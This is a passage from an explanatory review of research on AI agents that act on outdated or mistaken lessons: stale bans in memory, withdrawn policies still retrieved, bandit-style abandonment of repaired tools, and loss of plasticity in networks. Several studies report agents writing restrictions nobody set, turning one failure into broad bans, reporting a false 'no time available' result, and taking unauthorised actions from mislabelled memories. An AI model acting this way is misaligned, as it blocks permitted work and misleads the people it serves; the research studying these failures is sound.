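Redirecting a check requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date, so it helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical remedy. Nakayashiki tested three measures that a developer could take, the simplest of which is to allow more checks.

| Records the agent may check | Checked the ban's source | Expected from random choice | Gain from redirecting a check |
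|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With four checks, agents looked up the ban more often than they would have by choosing memories at random, so they weren't avoiding it altogether. They seem to have ranked it below the memories that supported their plan. But four checks cover two thirds of this store, and an agent with hundreds of memories could rarely check that large a share.

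Another option is a freshness label. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, and three of the six memories had a source record newer than the memory. Agents checked the discount's source in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. With the dates, they did look more often at another memory with a newer record, one that confirmed what they already believed. A date shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for the decision. The instructions may also have made the label less effective, because they described what the archive would return as the "original" record.

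The most effective remedy was one sentence telling agents to prefer checking memories that "state a limit or prohibition" on one of the available actions. Nakayashiki tested it with a memory store containing three limits, of which only the one on discounts was out of date. With two checks, agents given this rule looked up the source of the discount memory 99.7% of the time, up from 10.0%. After the discount ban was withdrawn, all 150 of their decisions agreed with the current record, compared with 16 of 150 without the rule. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

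This store suited the rule because the agent could check two of the three limits, and the outdated one concerned the most tempting action. With only one check, agents chose the right limit 43.7% of the time, not far above the 33.3% expected from a random pick. In a store with thirty limits, two random checks would include a particular limit about 7% of the time, so the agent would need some way to tell which limit matters most for its decision.

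The wording of such a rule also matters. In the follow-up study, Nakayashiki added an instruction to the memory store about what to check. Claude Opus 5 did not follow the instruction in any of 40 runs when it gave only the record's number. When it instead gave a reason, asking for a record that could overturn a rejected option, Opus followed it in all 40. When it gave both the number and the reason, Opus followed it in 2 of 40. Adding "set by the operator; follow it" to the combined version raised compliance from 1 run in 25 to all 25.

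Giving the reason also made Opus follow the current record in every decision after the ban was withdrawn, whereas it never did so without an instruction. But the same wording made Claude Fable 5.1 check the discount's source less often, in 2 of 25 runs instead of 12, and its decisions became 32 points worse. A developer would have to retest the wording with each new model.

Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, stores facts about a project with citations to the supporting code and verifies each fact just before using it (GitHub, 2026), so it doesn't have to choose which memories to check. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares the citations with the current branch, the version of the code in use. This works well when the cited source itself changes. But the original discount report never changed, so an agent that reread only that report would find the ban confirmed. The agent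 would also need the link from the report to its replacement.

Nakayashiki wrote both scenarios, including the records that lift the bans, and ran all the replications, so no other researcher has yet reproduced the effect in a different setting. The memory stores were also tiny, and a real archive may not return the newer record automatically. Above all, the study doesn't measure how often companies withdraw a ban and leave the old memory in place. If that is rare, an agent may be right to use its few checks elsewhere.

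### When the memory store returns a withdrawn rule

A memory system could spare agents this search by revoking the old rule. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five existing systems and found that none did so in every case. They studied withdrawn permissions rather than withdrawn restrictions like the discount ban. In one example, an old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a newer policy forbade it.

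Two systems, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with one setting changed, marked the old policy as invalid but still returned it above its replacement. Agents received the text of both policies without the mark, and they followed the withdrawn permission in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Filtering out marked records before the agent read them reduced this to zero, but telling the agent to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was current. In Nakayashiki's archive, the text showed which record had replaced which, and nearly every agent followed the replacement.

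The filter works only if the old policy is marked as ended. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems ordinary text describing the change, cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded that the old policy had ended. Zep recorded it in six of nine scenarios but did not pass the status on to applications. The researchers then built a guard that compares retrieved records and withholds the older of two that conflict. An early version inferred which record was older from the search ranking, and on one system it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one. When the final version can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict.

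A small model may still act on a request that the user has clearly withdrawn. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, had a user ask for several extra functions in a program and later cancel one. Qwen3-8B still included the cancelled function in 1.1% of programs when the user had made two requests, and in 40.3% when the user had made eight. Two stronger models almost never included it.

### Inferred limits and authorised rules

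The ban on discounts rested on a measurement, so a better measurement could overturn it. If the finance director had instead forbidden discounts above 20%, good retention figures might persuade the director to change the rule, but the agent should comply until that happens. An agent can use evidence about the world to check whether an inferred limit still holds, but for an authorised rule it needs a decision from the person who set it or from someone entitled to overrule them.

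An agent that mistakes the director's rule for an inference may drop it after one encouraging experiment, while an agent that mistakes its own inference for a rule may wait for permission without anyone knowing it is waiting. The discount study doesn't show how well agents tell rules from inferences, because the follow-up record contained both a corrected measurement and approval for the discount. A version in which the figures improved but nobody lifted the ban would test this. Agents can also stop following valid rules without any new evidence. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows, but continue to follow instructions to do something.

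An agent has to know who imposed a restriction to treat it correctly, but memory systems often lose this information. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. The user stated something directly in one history of each pair, while in the other the same statement came from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. They then had seven models write memories using seven sets of instructions.

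In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the unauthorised statements became memories that looked authorised. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of those statements. In a test that ran from writing the memory to acting on it, agents took an unauthorised action in 16.9% of cases. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory reduced this rate to zero, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The tests concerned actions that nobody had authorised, but if a memory loses its source, an agent could just as easily mistake an outside suggestion for a ban.

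An agent can also record a restriction that nobody set. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when a long task fills their context. In 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, two small models stated a restriction that the task's records did not support. In one case, the system rejected a request to publish to the wrong destination, and the agent then wrote in its summary that publishing to the right one required approval. The standing instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where requirements come from reduced such restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The effect of these restrictions on what the agent does next is less clear, since removing them from the summaries did not significantly reduce its requests for confirmation in the main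 test.

*ClawMMU* (2026) proposes a memory system that tracks authority automatically. Content the owner has approved has the level "Policy", while tool outputs and anything the model writes have the lowest level, "Evidence". A memory derived from several sources takes the lowest level among them, so an agent's own conclusion about discounts could never become company policy. If the owner revokes a source, every memory derived from it also becomes invalid. A drawback is that the model's paraphrase of the finance director's limit would also count only as Evidence, so the system would have to keep the director's own words.

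Developers can also build a prohibition into an agent so that no experience can change it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares this with a learned habit in a simple mathematical model. Two numbers, α and β, describe how inclined the agent is at the start to take an action that breaks a rule. If people never reward that action, then after *n* occasions the agent's chance of taking it is

α / (α + β + *n*)

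With α = 1 and β = 9, the chance falls from 10% to 1% after 90 occasions. With α = 10 and β = 90, it falls from 10% to only 5.3% over the same number of occasions, because the stronger starting disposition gives experience less weight. A built-in prohibition is the extreme case, in which experience has no weight. The agent never breaks the prohibition and bad examples can't train it away, but the agent also can't learn that the prohibition was wrong. That may suit a rule against deleting customer data, if a person reviews the rule from time to time, but it would be a poor way to store a conclusion about discounts from one experiment.

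## Options an agent stops trying after early failures

An agent that has stopped using a tool because of past failures, like the one that kept avoiding the booking service, usually has no record of later repairs. It can learn of a repair only by trying the tool again, which those failures make less likely. An agent that inherits an outdated ban, by contrast, can sometimes find the correction in an archive.

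Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that the name comes from a cat described by Mark Twain, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold lids too. Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organizations so often seem averse to risk and change. They argued that learners can seem this way without disliking risk, because a learner that repeats whatever has worked will stop trying options that start badly, including some that are better than they first looked.

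Using an overrated tool produces failures that correct the agent's estimate, but an agent that underrates a tool avoids it and gets no results that could correct the mistake. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners that choose a poor-looking option less often without dropping it.

An agent can stop trying a useful option because of bad luck alone. A tool that works 70% of the time fails on its first three calls in about one case in 37, so an agent that gives up on a tool after three initial failures would probably abandon two or three out of a hundred such tools.

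### A repaired tool that nobody tries

Suppose an agent can do a job with tool A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or tool B, which has failed all three times the agent tried it. The agent estimates success rates with the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for revocation, (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), where *s* counts successes and *f* counts failures. The formula treats every success rate as equally likely before any evidence. With three failures and no successes, B's estimated success rate is 0.2. Then a developer repairs B, which now succeeds 90% of the time.

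An agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate keeps using A, because A's long record keeps its estimate near 0.6. The agent loses an average of 0.3 successes per task for as long as it works.

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option that looks worse to learn about it. Suppose the agent tries B on one task in 20. If B still succeeds only 20% of the time, each trial loses 0.4 successes on average, or 0.02 per task. The agent would lose 20 successes over 1,000 tasks, but it could make up that loss in 67 tasks of regular use if B were repaired.

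How soon the agent switches depends on how it weighs old results against new ones. The table shows B's estimate as successful trials accumulate, first with all results counting fully, then with the old counts halved at each new observation.

| Successful trials in a row | All results count fully | Old counts halved each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
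| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

If the agent keeps its full counts, B needs six successes in a row to overtake A. At one trial of B every 20 tasks, that takes 120 tasks, during which the agent misses about 34 successes by using A instead of B. If the agent halves its counts, B needs three successes in a row, and the agent misses about 17.

Forgetting alone leads an agent back to an abandoned option only if the agent would choose that option knowing nothing about it. As the three failures fade, B's estimate rises from 0.2 towards 0.5, the formula's value when there is no evidence. A still looks better, so the agent doesn't try B again. A rat that has forgotten its shock does walk back into the dark compartment, because rats prefer the dark to begin with.

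Halving the counts also makes the agent forget too quickly for everyday use. After a long run of successes, a single failure would lower B's estimate to 0.5 and send the agent back to A. A tool that works 90% of the time fails about once in ten tasks, so the agent would keep abandoning the better tool. According to Denrell and March, learning that is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered makes a learner more willing to try new and risky things, but also more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

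### Deciding when to try again

Mathematicians call repeated choices of this kind bandit problems, after slot machines with unknown odds. A standard method adds a bonus to each option's estimate, with larger bonuses for options it has less evidence about, and picks the highest total. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses one version that gradually discounts old results and another that uses only the most recent ones. In either version, forgetting can lead the agent to try B again, because B's bonus grows as its old results count for less.

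The same work proves a limit on methods designed for a stable world. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the option that is best at the time. If a method's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks *T* when nothing changes, then its regret is at least on the order of *T* / log *T* when options can change. For a million tasks, that is about 72,000. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) cites a bound for discounting that grows with √*T* log *T* if the number of changes is fixed, which is about 14,000 for a million tasks. Both figures leave out constants, so only their growth rates can be compared. An agent that is nearly optimal while its tools stay the same will therefore adapt badly when one of them changes.

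Discounting requires guessing how quickly evidence goes out of date. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that a short window of recent results keeps discarding useful data, while a long one retains misleading data. For the algorithm it studies, no window length makes regret grow as slowly as possible, even if the world changes at most once.

The agent can instead test for changes and reset its beliefs when it detects one. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* reviews one method that resets only the option whose results have changed and another that resets every option. But a test can't detect a change in an option the agent has stopped trying, so the agent still needs to try abandoned options occasionally.

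If a second call does no harm, the agent could run B alongside A and compare the results. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists feedback about the option not chosen among the factors that affect how likely a hot stove effect is. In people, though, such feedback doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose 100 times between two buttons. One always gave 250 points, and the other gave either 500 or nothing. For some participants the chance of 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%, and for others it fell from 100%.

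In both conditions, the risky button was the better choice for about half the trials. Participants chose it 55% of the time when it was getting worse but only 35% when it was getting better. In the improving condition, they stuck with the safe button well after the halfway point, even when they could see what the risky one would have paid. A lack of information therefore can't be the only cause. People who relied more on recent experience adapted better in both conditions.

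Relying on recent results can also make the trap worse. In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the hot stove effect was strongest when learners gave recent results a large weight or nearly always picked the option that looked best. One bad result is enough to make a learner with a short memory abandon an option, but such a learner also notices an improvement sooner if it keeps receiving results from that option.

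People may also keep a false impression longer when they are trying to avoid losses. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two identical bags of coloured balls and arranged the first draws to make one bag look better. The false impression lasted in an experiment where people could lose money on a draw, but not in one where they could only win money or get nothing.

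### How little language models explore

Language models tend to settle on an option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate a task in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, a standard bandit algorithm mostly chose the better one and occasionally checked the other. The language models committed to one agent within the first few rounds and kept choosing it until the end, even though it was the worse one in many runs.

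Making a model's choices more random doesn't fix this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on one pair of options that each gave a reward 25% of the time and another pair with reward rates of 75% and 25%. The models explored too little in both cases. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, mainly changed how the behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy in place. Scheduling one trial of an abandoned option in every 20 tasks would be a more direct remedy, because the agent's program can enforce it.

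Training on bandit problems can make early abandonment more common. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models had lower regret after training but were more likely to permanently give up on the best option. In any one run, they chose it either almost always or very rarely, so the improved average score hid the runs in which they abandoned it.

An agent may also stop trying altogether. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that dropped an idea after one negative experiment, although first experiments often fail because of a bug in the code. After repeated failures, the part of the system that assigns work began to treat further attempts as futile. These are the developers' observations, and the paper gives no measured rate.

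The behaviour resembles learned helplessness, a term from the work of psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) explains that people who repeatedly suffer unpleasant events they can't control may stop trying to solve problems, even in a later situation they could control. According to the theory, they stop because they believe their actions make no difference. An agent might stop for a much simpler reason, such as a single line in its notes, so the similarity doesn't show that the cause is the same. Learned helplessness is also broader than the hot stove effect, in which the learner gives up one option and carries on with another.

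### A tool group that starts to work without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a different set of tools starts to work. The design follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape and learn only whether each choice was right. The experimenter then changes the rule without telling them.

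In the main test, an agent arranges meetings over up to 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time, and only one group works at any moment. The groups differ in name and description but do the same job, and a failed call returns no explanation. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. At turn 41, the run splits into three copies. A starts working again in one copy, B keeps working in another, and C starts working for the first time in the third. The two copies in which the working group changed split again in the same way at turn 66. Because the copies share the same history up to each split, Ye could compare an agent's behaviour after a change with its behaviour when nothing had changed.

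The test measures whether the agent called the working group at all, which it needed to do to complete the task, and its set-shifting accuracy. To calculate this accuracy, Ye took the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, then multiplied the shares together. The two measures can easily differ. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for accuracy, even if it completes every task.

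The table shows how often agents failed to call C when C was the only group that worked, and their average accuracy over the whole test. The adaptive prompt told them to stay with whichever tool had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Missed C | Missed C, adaptive prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
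| gpt-5.5 | 18% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 36% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 34% | 44% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 61% | 52% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Agents were better at returning to a group that had worked before than to one that had not. When A started working again at turn 41, mimo-v2.5 called it in every turn, while gemini-3.5-flash-lite missed it in 17% of turns. When C started working instead, mimo-v2.5 missed it in 39% of turns and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 57%.

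In one run, mimo-v2.5 responded to the change by calling tools from A and B eight times in one turn without trying C. It then drafted an email saying no time was available and asking for other days. A deepseek-v4-pro agent had used only A since the start, ignored the change to B and later the change to C, and took a meeting time from the output of a time-zone tool. Both agents kept to their routine, and they don't seem to have avoided C because it had failed. Their behavior is closer to the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to persist with a familiar solution, though the causes may differ.

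gpt-5.5's low accuracy is misleading because the model often called several groups at once. In the first period when C worked, it called all three groups in 51% of turns and completed 87% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, behaved similarly and completed 99%. Calling every group wastes calls but ensures that the agent notices when another group starts to work. This is fine for looking up a free time, but calling three tools that each send an email would send it three times.

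Much of gpt-5.5's improvement with the adaptive prompt must therefore have come from dropping unnecessary calls, since the prompt told it not to mix groups. The fall in missed turns from 18% to 0% is a better measure of the practical benefit. The prompt also helped deepseek-v4-pro find C, but barely changed the accuracy of the other two models. The accuracy of gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro stayed about the same with clearer error messages, which said that the failed tools were temporarily unavailable, though Ye ran only four or five trials of each.

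The adaptive prompt also suits this test unusually well, because a single failure always means that the group has stopped working. In the earlier example, with A at 60% and the repaired B at 90%, an agent that followed the same rule and switched after every failure would use B for 80% of tasks and succeed 84% of the time, much better than staying with A. But if B still worked only 20% of the time, the agent would succeed in 47% of tasks instead of 60%. It would lose 0.13 successes per task, compared with 0.02 if it tried B on one task in 20.

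### One failed combination becomes a general ban

An agent that draws too broad a rule from one failure can also rule out options it has never tried. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played 20 text games whose rules they had to discover. In one game, GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and then fuse gems into more valuable ones. The best possible score is 791.

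One agent used Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each round of play. The agent tried only one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. By the fifth round, its instructions banned any fusion of second- or third-tier gems, although at least one of these fusions would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over the five rounds.

In a run with a different setup, Claude Opus 5 concluded after a failed fusion that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, which is far better than 83 but only 54% of the maximum.

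In these runs, the agent avoids a whole category of options. An agent that remembered "jade with opal makes slag" would stop trying one recipe, while one that remembers "don't fuse second-tier gems" stops trying every recipe of that kind. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a related bias in people, who may attend to only some features of an option and so avoid good options that share a feature with a bad one. The gem agent similarly attended to the tier and ignored which particular gems were involved.

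Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events it came from. Their results partly support keeping the original record. With Kimi K3, an agent that reread its full history did better on all four measures than agents that used summarized lessons or workflows. Across three models, it had the highest average score and improved the most, but two other methods reached higher peaks. The researchers attribute the Kimi K3 result to the way processing the history can turn an incomplete understanding into rules that later rounds keep following, but they add that the jade and opal case doesn't establish this as the cause.

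The top three human players of each game varied their actions more than agents did. The average similarity between their action sequences in consecutive rounds was 0.54, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.66 for agents using Claude Opus 5. After a worse round, these humans set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. But they were the best of 21 to 30 players, and the average participant's peak score was lower than nearly every agent's. Varying actions probably helps only if the player also learns from the results.

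### Lessons drawn from bad luck

The gem agent's failure was informative, since jade and opal would have made slag every time, but many failures are accidental. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes a lesson after a good tool fails by chance.

The study used 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the previous run, an agent had chosen the better tool and got a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, that run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

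The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when they were given the lesson from the failure. They did so 0.4% of the time when they were instead given an irrelevant note or a lesson written after the better tool had succeeded. Neither the failure nor the lesson was enough on its own to mislead them. The models saw the failure in all three of these cases, and when they were given the same lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

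Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Some of the switches to the worse tool are defensible, because a recent error can be a sign that a tool has broken. In the half of the tasks where that was possible, the effect of the lesson was 18.1 percentage points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points.

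An agent should weigh a tool's failures against how often the tool normally fails. Suppose the better tool works 84% of the time, the other works 60% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the better one has just broken down completely. After one failure, the chance that it is broken is 6%, so the agent should keep using it. After two failures in a row, the chance is 28%, and both tools are about equally likely to work. After three, it is 71%, and the agent should switch. In the study, the lessons led some models to switch after one failure.

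Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first had the model judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instructions after successes as after failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The better tool stayed better in every task, so the study can't show whether these instructions would also make an agent slower to notice a tool that had really broken.

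### Showing failure lessons only when they apply

In three of Nakayashiki's printed examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run. The advice was reasonable, but in the next session the agent applied it to its first choice, before any error had occurred.

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that lessons about failures should stay out of the agent's context until a matching failure occurs. A lesson such as "broaden the query after several empty searches" is useful only once that has happened. If it is always visible, the agent has to judge at every step whether it applies. In one online shopping task, an agent with such lessons found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

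The researchers first removed the failure lessons from the notes of ACE, an existing method that keeps its notes permanently in the context, and found that these lessons had hurt performance on balance. Without them, the average score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 0.335 to 0.391, and the share of steps completed on a set of recorded web tasks rose from 0.562 to 0.643.

Their own system, Sentry, keeps the lessons in a separate store and works alongside the agent:

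1. It examines the agent's latest action and its last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that don't match what the agent has observed.
2. If it finds a problem, it retrieves up to five lessons about the same kind of failure and uses them to guide the next step.
3. It examines the following ten steps to judge whether the agent recovered, without seeing the task's score.
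4. It stores a new lesson only if the agent did recover.

An invalid action takes a simpler route, in which the agent just has to correct it.

Sentry scored 0.251 on unseen WebShop tasks without stored lessons and 0.364 with a fixed set of lessons shown only when needed. When the researchers also kept the full set in the context permanently, the score fell to 0.296, although the system still retrieved the relevant lessons after each failure. This drop is the strongest evidence for their argument, because the lessons were the same and only their visibility changed.

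The researchers tested whether the interventions themselves helped by copying 200 runs at the moment Sentry would step in and letting one copy continue without help. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with help and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in the rest. Over all four benchmarks, Sentry used 54% more text than the agent alone. The main tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A larger open model also improved, but stronger models may be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply.

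Ji and colleagues did not test tools that break and are later repaired. If a developer stored "tool B doesn't work, use A" in the same way, the agent would not see the warning when choosing a tool, so it could try B and discover that it had been repaired. If B was still broken, the agent would fail once, see the warning and switch to A. That one failure would be acceptable for a search tool but not for one that makes payments.

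## Early lessons fixed in a network's weights

Sentry can hide a lesson about a broken tool because the lesson is stored as a piece of text. A neural network instead learns through training, in which a program measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce that error. Each lesson ends up as small changes to a great many weights, which also serve other lessons. The lesson therefore has no separate entry to delete, and no date or link to the examples behind it.

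Developers can try to overwrite a single fact by editing the weights, but *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) notes that such edits often fail to carry over to questions that take several steps to answer. For example, after an edit to update the name of a company's chief executive, a model might name the right person but still give the predecessor's birthplace when someone asks where the chief executive was born. Developers usually correct a network by training it further, but early lessons can interfere with that too.

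### The primacy bias

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that such a network can fit its first experiences so closely that it learns badly from later ones. They named the effect after people's tendency to form an opinion from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to what follows.

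Their agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It stored every experience in a replay buffer and normally made one training update, on a sample from the buffer, for each step it took. In the experiment, the agent collected 100 experiences, and the researchers updated it on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

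Nobody would train an agent that way in practice, but an agent that made nine updates per step also did badly. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new network with random weights, the new network improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore already collected the evidence it needed but couldn't learn from it. An agent that avoids a repaired tool has a different problem, because it never collects the evidence that the tool now works.

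Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by resetting the network's last layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resets raised the typical score of one algorithm by 26% on a set of Atari games, and those of two others by 31% and 34% on simulated control tasks. Performance dropped after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from everything in the buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, performance was much worse.

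How much to reset depended on the task. In the Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, probably because the earlier layers had learned to interpret the screen and that learning remained useful. In some control tasks, the researchers could reset the whole network. Resets helped most when the agent trained many times on each experience. They gave no major benefit on a running task that the agent already learned reliably.

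A reset discards the agent's conclusions but keeps the evidence. An agent with written notes could do the same by deleting its lessons and deriving new ones from its old logs. This only works if the logs still exist, and in Claude Code they may not.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the primacy bias. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hussing and colleagues traced it in 2024 to runaway value estimates rather than overfitting. These agents learn partly from their own predictions of future reward, and early on they have tried too few actions to correct a prediction that is far too high. Nikishin and colleagues also saw cases in which inflated predictions persisted for hundreds of thousands of steps. A reset would help under either explanation.

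### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

A network can also become worse at learning even when its training starts normally. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks would mean the network was learning less well.

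On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was only slightly above that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or below it. Changing the size of the training steps affected when the decline came but did not prevent it.

In another test, a simulated ant learned to walk while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every time. The data an agent learns from keeps changing with its behaviour, even when its environment stays the same.

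Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning that they hardly responded to anything, and others had become near copies of each other. The weights had also grown. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training proceeds. For every unit, it keeps a running score *u* of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

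Here *h* is the unit's current output and Σ|*w*| is the total size of its outgoing weights. The method then works as follows:

1. It trains the whole network in the usual way and updates the scores.
2. When a replacement is due, it picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer, ignoring units that are still new.
3. It gives that unit fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already computes.
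4. It protects the unit for a set number of updates, because a unit with no outgoing weights starts with a score of zero and would otherwise be replaced at once.

Continual backpropagation rarely replaces units. In a test where the network had to recognize a growing number of image classes, it replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates. The ordinary network ended that test 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated this loss of accuracy. A simpler method, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, also kept the picture-sorting network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

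Continual backpropagation frees units for new learning but doesn't specifically target wrong lessons. If the network relies heavily on an outdated habit, the units that produce it have high scores, so they aren't replaced. Ordinary training still has to correct the habit, although the network should be better able to learn the correction.

These tests may exaggerate the problem, because they switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found that networks lost much less plasticity. A network can adjust to gradual change in small steps, but a sudden change can leave it stuck with a poor solution. They compare gradual change to the way the word "sick" acquired the meaning "cool" while people kept using the old one.

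### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks. Catastrophic forgetting is almost the reverse problem, in which new learning erases old and the network does badly on earlier tasks. In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, and then on sums that add two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first correctly.

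The same training can cause both forgetting and loss of plasticity. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, forgot earlier tasks and also became slower to learn later ones. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents played several Atari games in rotation, using a type of unit that helps preserve plasticity. In most of the games, they still fell further behind with each return, compared with an agent that played the same game without interruption.

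Some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to use information that the network still holds. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a series of classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer. This retraining closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together for methods that rehearse old examples or imitate the earlier model, and about three quarters of it for plain training on one task after another.

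The output layer had apparently come to favour recent answers, while the layers below it kept much of the older knowledge. This measures only what can be recovered, however, and a deployed model with the old output layer would still give the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that, in the lower layers, training methods that better preserved the structure needed for old tasks gained less from new ones.

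### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Language models might be less vulnerable because they can learn from examples in their context without changing their weights. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past experience and processed it with a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The loss of plasticity disappeared in the tasks they tried, and they suggest that learning from context may be the reason.

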